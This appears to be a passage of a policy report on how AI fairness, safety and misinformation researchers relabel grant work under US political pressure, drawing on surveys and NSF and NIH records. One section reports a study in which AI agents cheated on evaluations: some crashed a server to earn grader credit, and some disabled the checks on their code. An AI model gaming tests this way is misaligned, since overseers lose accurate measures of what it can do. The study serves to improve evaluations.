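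A safety project might have one team plant a hidden fault in a language model and a second team look for it. The project could be relabeled as security research with almost no changes, because a spy or a dishonest contractor could plant such a fault. But the researchers may have designed the test because similar faults could arise by accident in training. If they take the security label literally, they might study how to keep intruders away from the training data and never study whether ordinary training produces such faults.

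A funder can avoid this by defining security broadly, and at least one federal office has done so. In January 2026, CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* sought outside advice on AI systems that act on a user's behalf. NIST's description of the request covers models that might harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs", including those that pursue misaligned objectives. A researcher who studies unintended goals could respond without disguising the work. Princeton University researchers used the request to raise a reliability problem, reporting that an agent often produces different results when it repeats the same task under identical conditions. This can be a security threat even if the agent's goals are fine.

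CAISI's work shows how the question can still be studied in a narrower form. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports a search of CAISI's records for cases in which AI agents had cheated on tests. In one internal test, agents were supposed to break into a server through a specific known flaw. Some instead crashed the server with a generic attack, and the automatic grader gave them credit. This happened in at least 4.8 percent of the records for that test. On a programming test, agents passed at least 0.2 percent of the time by disabling the checks on their code.

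This is a small example of a system pursuing a goal its makers did not intend, with no attacker involved. An engineer who looked only at the scores would have counted these runs as successes. Hamin and Edelman treat the cheating mainly as a threat to the validity of the tests, so they advise evaluators to read the records, close the loopholes and state the rules clearly. An AI safety researcher would want all of that, but would also ask questions that a project on measurement could easily leave out: whether training had rewarded the cheating, whether the same agent would cheat in a real job, and how to train one that wouldn't.

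### False claims, fraud, foreign influence and provenance

Three labels could replace "misinformation", but none of them covers the whole field.

*Fraud* requires deception for gain. A team could study fake investment offers or counterfeit receipts under this label, and few politicians of either party would object. But a worried parent who shares a false rumor about a vaccine isn't defrauding anyone, so the label excludes research on sincere mistakes, which are a large part of what misinformation researchers study.

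Whether a message counts as *foreign influence* depends on who is behind it, so even a true story can qualify if a hostile government secretly promotes it. The label protects research on covert accounts and propaganda and gives the researchers a national security purpose. But it leaves out false claims that Americans make to each other, which were at the center of the dispute over social media.

*Provenance* is the record of where a file came from and how people have edited it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the best-known standard for it. Under that standard, a camera or editing program attaches a digitally signed record, called a Content Credential, to a picture or recording. The federal government already treats Content Credentials as a security measure. Guidance from the U.S. Department of Defense describes them as a way to keep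 trust in media from eroding further.

Provenance research overlaps most with misinformation research when the lie is about the file itself. If someone posts an old picture of a flood and says the flood happened this morning, a surviving record of the picture's date can expose the lie. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) lists fraud, attacks on reputations and political manipulation among the harms of fabricated media. A team could also reuse much of the headline experiment's design by showing a provenance label to half of the volunteers and comparing what each half chooses to share.

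A record of where content came from doesn't establish that the content is true. C2PA (2025), which designed the standard, writes that Content Credentials "do not provide value judgments" about whether provenance data are true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a valid signature shows which key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its statements are correct. Even accurate records can mislead people if an app displays them badly, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026).

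Provenance research does not assess whether a claim is true. An unedited video of a real doctor saying that a vaccine causes infertility would pass a provenance check, though the claim is false. An AI-generated diagram that correctly explains how the vaccine works would be labeled as machine-made. Many rumors are only typed sentences, and a signature on one would show at most who wrote it.

This limit is also the label's main political advantage. Nobody has to decide which opinions are false, so the work avoids the strongest Republican objection to misinformation research. It would also be easier to reconcile with NSF's rule against research that "advances a preferred narrative". However, *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) points out that provenance doesn't help when someone strips the record from a file or uses a tool that never attached one. Provenance can raise confidence in an official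 announcement, but most of the internet will remain unverified.

### What carries over under each label

| Original question | New label | What carries over | What can drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does software make more errors for some groups of people? | Robustness | Accuracy for each group, and methods for raising the lowest | Equal accuracy as a goal, or the whole comparison if the team reports only an overall figure |
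| Does software select one group less often? | Robustness or reliability | Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity | Selection rates, and whether a difference is a fault |
| Can people use a model to do harm? | Security | Nearly everything | Harm by careless users who mean well |
| Does a model malfunction? | Reliability | Failure rates and stress tests | Harm by a system that follows a bad specification |
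| Does a model pursue a goal its makers did not intend? | Security | Monitoring, limits on access, tests for planted faults | How such goals arise in training and how to prevent them, unless the funder defines security broadly |
| Which false claims spread, and who believes them? | Fraud | Deception for gain | Sincere mistakes |
| Which false claims spread, and who believes them? | Foreign influence | Covert campaigns by other governments | False claims that start at home |
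| Which false claims spread, and who believes them? | Provenance | The origin and editing history of files, and experiments with labels | Whether a claim is true, and why people believe it |

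## Does relabeling change the research itself?

Narrowing or abandoning a project changes the research by definition. Substituting words or reframing the project leaves the plan of work alone at first, but it might later affect what a team measures, whom it hires or what it proposes next. No one seems to have tested this in AI research, and the evidence comes mostly from medicine, political science and economics.

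### How a new description could change the work

Suppose the call-center team wins its grant under the reframed title, "Dependable Speech Recognition for Emergency Response", and still intends to compare four dialects.

The title may already have influenced who reviewed the proposal. *The Elasticity of Science*, by the economist Kyle Myers, explains that at NIH, specialists in a field score each application, which then competes for money with others sent to the same institute. A different description can therefore change the reviewers or the competitors. Fairness researchers might tell the call-center team to record more speakers of the rarest dialect, while signal-processing engineers might ask for more sirens. Both requests are reasonable, and a team that wants the money will usually agree.

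Once the grant starts, the team reports its progress against its stated aims. Under NIH's grants policy, as quoted by Good Science Project, renegotiated aims are conditions of the award, and recipients "must obtain prior approval" for some changes. If the aims mention accuracy in emergencies but not dialect, the team can leave the dialect comparison out of its reports, which makes it the easiest thing to cut when money runs short.

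Choices about data are harder to reverse. To compare dialects, the team has to ask volunteers about their background, get an ethics board to approve the questions, and store the answers. Someone might cut those questions because the new description doesn't call for them. Experts could later guess a speaker's dialect from the recording, but they would sometimes be wrong.

The description also affects who joins the lab. An advertisement for a doctoral student in robust speech processing will attract different people from one about language and fairness, and after five years the lab may have a lot of expertise in noise and little in dialects. Its next proposal will probably build on its latest results. If those are about sirens and bad phone lines, the new project will be too, and the lab will have stopped studying dialects without anyone deciding to.

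### Why the work might stay much the same

An abstract only loosely determines a lab's daily work. A few hundred words written for the public are too short to specify which recordings a student should analyze this week, and a program officer with many grants to oversee can't check whether the daily work matches the abstract.

The government also gives up some control when it funds research by grant. In *Who Decides What Science Gets Done?*, Ginexi contrasts grants with the contracts that paid for American medical research during the Second World War. Contracts gave the government control over the goals, while with grants it trusts scientists to choose the problems. That contrast has weakened. Bloomfield points out in a law article that federal grants have long come with conditions, such as rules on biosafety and the treatment of human subjects. NIH now also negotiates over the aims of the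 research.

Researchers are also attached to their questions, having spent years on training and data collection. Myers (2020) used data from NIH, which sometimes invites applications on a particular topic, to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction. He found that even a small change takes a substantial amount of funding. The extra expense may still be worthwhile for the funder, since more productive scientists seem to pursue these grants.

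Myers's result suggests that a scientist who can satisfy a funder by changing ten words will usually leave the research unchanged. But he studied offers of money for new topics, whereas many applicants since 2025 have feared losing money for their existing ones, and a federal grant is a substantial amount. His data also come from medicine. An AI team could move from studying dialects to studying sirens by making new recordings, so it might switch more cheaply than a biologist who needs a new laboratory.

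### What researchers say they did

The most direct evidence on how scientists respond to a political list of grants comes from a 2003 dispute over NIH funding. In July, Patrick Toomey, then a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, proposed taking back the money for five grants, four of them for research on sexual behavior. The House rejected his amendment by two votes. In October, a congressional aide mistakenly sent NIH a list of more than 250 grants instead of a list of ten. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later claimed to have written the longer list.

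For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 of the scientists two to three years later and then sent a survey to all 162 whose grants had come under attack. Eighty-two completed it. Of these, 51 percent had removed "red flag" words, 17 percent had dropped studies or decided not to renew them, and 7 percent had reframed studies to make them less sensitive. One scientist who had changed words wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'".

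Some of what Kempner calls reframing narrowed the research by changing whom the scientists studied. One sexuality researcher stopped studying single people with minority sexual preferences and studied married heterosexual couples instead. About 20 of the 82 scientists said they had reframed or dropped studies, although NIH had not canceled any grants.

Most of the scientists who changed words considered the changes cosmetic. But a few told Kempner that NIH staff sometimes went beyond rephrasing, and one said the advice could amount to "doing a different project". These accounts are the best direct evidence that a conversation about wording can turn into one about content.

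Kempner's study relied on people's memories, had no comparison group and did not compare the proposals themselves. She acknowledges that she can't show that the controversy caused the changes. The people who answered may also have been unusual. Three scientists declined because they feared someone would subpoena the data, while eight were enthusiastic about taking part.

The situation in AI is only partly comparable. Researchers in the Cruz database also learned that politicians had singled out their grants, and they then saw NSF cancel hundreds of awards, so the pressure on them was probably stronger. But a fairness researcher may have less reason to drop her topic, because she can accurately describe part of her work as robustness, while it is hard to describe a study of gay men without mentioning gay men.

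Surveys since 2025 have found more self-censorship, but they measure it loosely. SciOPS, a survey project at Arizona State University, reports that 55 percent of academic scientists had edited keywords in research proposals. In Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*, the survey's researchers describe the same answer as having "reviewed or adjusted" keywords, which would include scientists who checked the wording and left it alone. Almost half had reframed research topics, which could mean anything from a new title to a new subject. More than a third had abandoned some of their plans.

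Ruediger, McCracken and Barefield (2026) surveyed university researchers in the fall of 2025 for *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*. One in five respondents had avoided certain topics during the previous five years because of changes in state law or policy. In the 21 states with laws against teaching "divisive concepts" or similar restrictions, the share was 29 percent. The question was about state laws, so the answers are weak evidence about federal grants. The survey also had a response rate below 3 percent.

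| Survey | Who answered | Changed words | Reframed | Dropped or avoided research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kempner, 2006 | 82 scientists whose NIH grants critics had named | 51% | 7% | 17% |
| Ruediger and colleagues, 2025 | 4,003 researchers, 73 of them in computer science | Not asked | Not asked | 20%, because of state laws |
| SciOPS, 2026 | Academic scientists, in a nationally representative sample | 55%, possibly including some who only checked | Almost half | More than a third |

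None of these surveys provides much evidence about AI research. Computer scientists in Ruediger and colleagues' survey were about as likely as social scientists to have avoided topics, but the sample included only 73 computer scientists, so the true difference could be large in either direction. The SciOPS percentages cover academic scientists in general, not AI researchers.

The surveys also do not show why the research changed. In *Impacts on faculty following political shifts and grant terminations*, a study of faculty in an NIH program that had lost its funding, many respondents said they had adapted their language or their research agendas. One said fear among local Spanish speakers had made it hard to recruit volunteers, which might shrink that researcher's study population even if nobody reworded the abstract.

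### Political science under new names

NSF's treatment of political science shows what can happen when the funder changes the wording. In 2013 Congress adopted an amendment by Senator Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican, that barred NSF from funding political science unless its director certified that a project promoted national security or the country's economic interests. NSF canceled its fall 2013 round of political science grants and resumed funding the next fiscal year.

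In 2019 NSF replaced its Political Science Program with two new ones, "Security and Preparedness" and "Accountable Institutions and Behavior". Social Science Space's *NSF Changing How It Positions for Many Social Science Programs* (2019) reports that Arthur Lupia, who ran NSF's social science directorate, described such changes as common practice and useful for connecting research with national interests. In its *FAQ* about the change, NSF says the value of some programs "was not always apparent" and promises to keep funding basic research. Officials also hoped that presenting the programs differently would make political science less of a target in Congress.

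The American Political Science Association (APSA) did not support the change. In *An Update on Political Science at the NSF*, APSA says it was concerned that NSF would unintentionally limit the scope of the research it funded.

The old program had no set theme, though it mostly paid for large statistical studies. Security and Preparedness covers subjects such as international relations, political violence and political economy, all under the heading of global and national security. Accountable Institutions and Behavior covers voting, public opinion, political institutions and public policy. Most of the old subjects fit one of these two programs, but a political economist who studies inequality might now feel obliged to explain how that work relates to security.

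No one seems to have published a comparison of the grants that NSF made before and after the change. The closest substitute is *Political Science at the NSF*, a survey of people who had won standard grants from the old program in its last ten years. They read the new descriptions and considered how they would apply for the same project again. The survey went to 189 people, and the published percentages imply that about 101 answered:

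- 45 would apply without changing anything
- 31 would change only the framing
- 12 would change both the framing and the substance
- 13 would not apply to either program

So about a quarter of researchers whom NSF had already judged worth funding expected to alter the substance of their project or not apply, because of a change that NSF described as a matter of presentation. Three-quarters of the respondents also thought the new themes would shift the focus of the research NSF funds. But these are predictions, and people who disliked the change had more reason to answer. Some of the 12 might have learned from a program officer that their old project was still welcome.

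The survey is most relevant to federal offices that rename themselves. It suggests that researchers treat a program's name as an instruction, even when the funder says it isn't one. An AI researcher who sees "security" in a program's name may leave out a fairness question that the program officer would have accepted.

A funder can reduce this risk by showing researchers that it still wants the same kind of proposal. When NSF renamed its part of a program on endangered languages, also in 2019, it committed to keep using experts on endangered languages as reviewers, and the new program had a budget comparable to the old one's.

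The new names may not protect political science for long. In April 2026 NSF's interim leaders began planning to dissolve the directorate that runs both programs, according to a vendor's blog, Granted AI (2026). If that is right, the economics and sociology programs, which had kept their names, would lose their directorate too.

### Comparing the words with the work

Surveys depend on what people remember and admit. Xie and colleagues instead compared edited NIH summaries with records that the 2025 reviews did not cover, such as the public register of clinical trials.

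Their first finding, that a grant's wording was a good predictor of whom the researchers enrolled, weakens the argument that the words in a summary have little to do with the work. In trials linked to grants whose titles mentioned Black populations, the share of Black participants was 60 percentage points higher than in trials linked to grants that didn't mention them. When only the abstract or a short statement of public health relevance mentioned them, the difference was 30 points. These figures cover only the 2 percent of new grants that had suitable trial data.

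Grant summaries changed in 2025, but the trials themselves changed much less. Among trials already running that January, 4.5 percent of those whose grant summaries no longer named the population had stopped early or paused by September 2026, compared with 2.5 percent of those whose summaries were unchanged. Researchers registered new trials naming the population at almost the same rate in both groups. The rules on who could join a trial changed more often. Of 45 trials whose grant summaries had dropped a population's name, 7 (16 percent) also dropped it from their entry rules, compared with 5 of 105 trials (5 percent) whose summaries were unchanged. The differences in stopping or pausing and in entry rules could both be due to chance.

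The stated plans changed far more than the trials did. Reviewers compared 150 pairs of summaries in which the second version no longer contained any term on NIH's later screening list. In 70 pairs, both reviewers found that some research content from the first version was missing or different in the second. In 68, neither did, and they disagreed about the other 12. So the stated research changed in about half the pairs, though removing a population's name could by itself count as a change.

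Many research teams probably kept doing roughly what they had been doing, at least for the first year and a half. But a trial that is already recruiting is expensive to redesign, and effects on new projects could take years to appear. Computer scientists also seldom register their experiments in advance, so an outsider can't make the same check on an AI project.

Economics papers suggest that whether researchers change only their wording or also their subject depends on the topic. Rohner and colleagues classified each abstract by whether it used a flagged word in a relevant sense and, separately, by its topic regardless of wording. At universities that depend heavily on federal money, flagged environmental words became less common relative to other American universities, but the estimated change in papers *about* the environment was close to zero. Papers on gender and race that used flagged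 words also became less common, and the estimated decline barely changed when the researchers included papers on those topics that avoided the words.

The list of flagged words probably explains the contrast. Before 2025, only 25 percent of the papers on the environment used a flagged word for it, so economists had plenty of other ways to describe the subject. For gender and race the figure was 85 percent, and it is hard to write about women's wages without the word "women". All these estimates are imprecise, and they come from working papers rather than grants. But they suggest that a fairness researcher can keep more of her subject if she can describe it accurately without the flagged words. That is easier for a comparison of dialects than for a study of sexism in chatbots.

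Relabeling can change the research itself when the words are part of the results. The journal editor who wanted "accuracy" in place of "diversity" also asked the European authors to drop a statement containing the words "does not encourage diversity in higher positions in academia". According to Hyrynsalmi and colleagues, such changes would have removed core parts of the authors' findings.

### A study that could settle the question

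A convincing test would follow the same AI researchers from one proposal to the next and on to the resulting papers. It could work like this:

1. Collect pairs of proposals from researchers who applied for fairness, AI safety or misinformation grants before 2025 and applied again afterward. Include rejected proposals, and record who stopped applying.
2. Collect similar pairs from computer scientists whose subjects involve no flagged words, and pairs from before 2025, to see how much projects normally change.
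3. Add the award abstracts, progress reports, papers, and published data and code.
4. Have reviewers who don't know the dates or the titles read only the methods. They should record the research question, whom or what the team studies, what data it collects, and whether it reports results for each group.
5. Compare projects that changed their description with projects that kept it.

Reviewers need concrete questions. "Does the team record each speaker's dialect?" is much easier to answer than "Has the purpose changed?" Xie and colleagues' reviewers at first disagreed on 36 of 80 cases when they judged whether edits had changed a project's aims or only its wording.

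Suppose 80 percent of the papers from fairness grants reported errors for each group before 2025, and 60 percent did afterward. Suppose also that computer scientists in the comparison group kept to their original main measurement 80 percent of the time before 2025 and 75 percent afterward. Ordinary drift would then account for about 5 points of the 20-point drop, leaving 15 to explain. If most of those 15 points came from relabeled projects whose proposals had kept the comparison of errors between groups, that would be good evidence that reframing leads to narrowing. If relabeled projects reported these comparisons as often as the others did, relabeling would look mostly cosmetic.

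The design's one serious weakness is that researchers choose whether to relabel. Those who do may care less about the original question, or may already have been planning to leave it. Interviews could help, and so could proposals that researchers drafted before January 2025 but submitted afterward, because the first draft shows what they wanted to do before the reviews began.

Getting the documents would also be difficult. Anyone can request a funded NSF proposal, but researchers would need universities to supply the rejected ones, as two did for the study of language models in grant writing. Grants commonly last several years and papers come later, so a full answer for the 2025 proposals is unlikely before the end of the decade.

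### Should researchers relabel their work?

Supporters of relabeling mainly want the work to continue. A lab without a grant loses staff and may never be able to fill the gap in its data. Other funding is scarce. Kempner's interviewees generally preferred a politically safe NIH proposal to private money, because they thought only federal grants could pay for projects of the size they wanted. Private funders had even more applicants after the 2025 cuts. Hyrynsalmi and colleagues report that proposals to one of them, the Spencer Foundation, increased fivefold.

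Relabeling can preserve a project only if officials object to the word and not to the subject. NIH grants that named sexual or gender minorities were 38 percentage points more likely to be terminated than other grants, even after Xie and colleagues adjusted for how many listed terms the grants contained. For grants that named Black populations, the adjusted difference was close to zero. A synonym would probably not have saved many of the terminated projects. A new title also offers little protection to research meant to combat misinformation, because NSF's policy is against that goal.

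The strongest objection to relabeling is that it lacks candor. Taxpayers are entitled to know what they are paying for, and voters chose a president who had promised to stop funding certain kinds of research. Scientists who disguise that research override the voters' decision and give officials a reason to distrust every other applicant, including those who really do work on robustness.

Defenders reply that one project can honestly serve several purposes. Congress gave applicants seven broader-impact goals to choose from, and people don't generally call it deceptive to stress the one the funder cares about most. Program officers have often suggested the changes themselves. This defense holds if the full proposal still describes everything the team will do, but not if, for example, the team omits a planned comparison of dialects to avoid objections. A practical test is whether the finished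 paper would surprise the program officer.

The legal risk of relabeling depends on what the new words describe. Trump's January 2025 order requires grant recipients to certify that they run no diversity programs that violate anti-discrimination law, and to agree that their compliance matters to whether they get paid. These terms expose them to liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. If a university renames an internship for women "Fair Access" and still turns men away, the certification may be false, and the new name could look like evidence that the university knew it was false.

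The organizers of Code4Lib, a conference for library programmers, faced a similar problem when their host, Carnegie Mellon University, decided that the conference's diversity scholarship raised concerns under civil rights law. According to Hyrynsalmi and colleagues, the organizers considered moving the scholarship information to another website but concluded that this wouldn't solve the problem. They kept the scholarship and gave up the venue.

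However, measuring error rates for four dialects doesn't discriminate against anyone, whatever the project is called. The certification is therefore a reason to be careful with outreach and hiring, but a much weaker reason to worry about the wording of a research question. Misrepresenting the research plan would be a separate problem, with or without the certification.

Relabeling also damages the public record. Kempner could not use keyword searches to find out whether NIH had cut its funding for sexuality research, because the scientists had removed the keywords. The same problem is happening on a larger scale. NIH's published spending on minority health fell from $2.6 billion in 2024 to $1.9 billion in 2025, and the totals don't show how much of the fall is lost research and how much is edited text. If fairness researchers all write "robustness", neither civil rights groups nor senators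 who want to cut federally funded audits of speech software will be able to find them.

Researchers can partly repair this by using plain keywords in their papers and data, which the funder doesn't edit. But papers appear years after the money is spent and don't show how much a project cost, so they are a poor substitute for an honest grant abstract. Researchers can also argue that the agencies caused the problem, since they would have no reason to hide a word if using it carried no penalty.

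Critics also say that a researcher who drops "fairness" accepts the claim that fairness is a partisan subject. Each person who drops the word makes those who keep it more conspicuous. Some of the scientists on the 2003 list instead called their place on it a "badge of honor", though Kempner found that they censored themselves too.

A conservative might reply that the old vocabulary was already political. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites surveys in which many academics said they would discriminate against conservatives in areas such as hiring and grants, and right-leaning academics censored themselves more than left-leaning ones. Some researchers wrote "equitable" only because they thought an earlier administration wanted it, and they lose nothing by deleting it. Accusing researchers of surrender is fairer when the deleted word names what they measure.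 The accusation is also easier to make from a tenured position than from a lab that needs its next grant to pay a student's salary.
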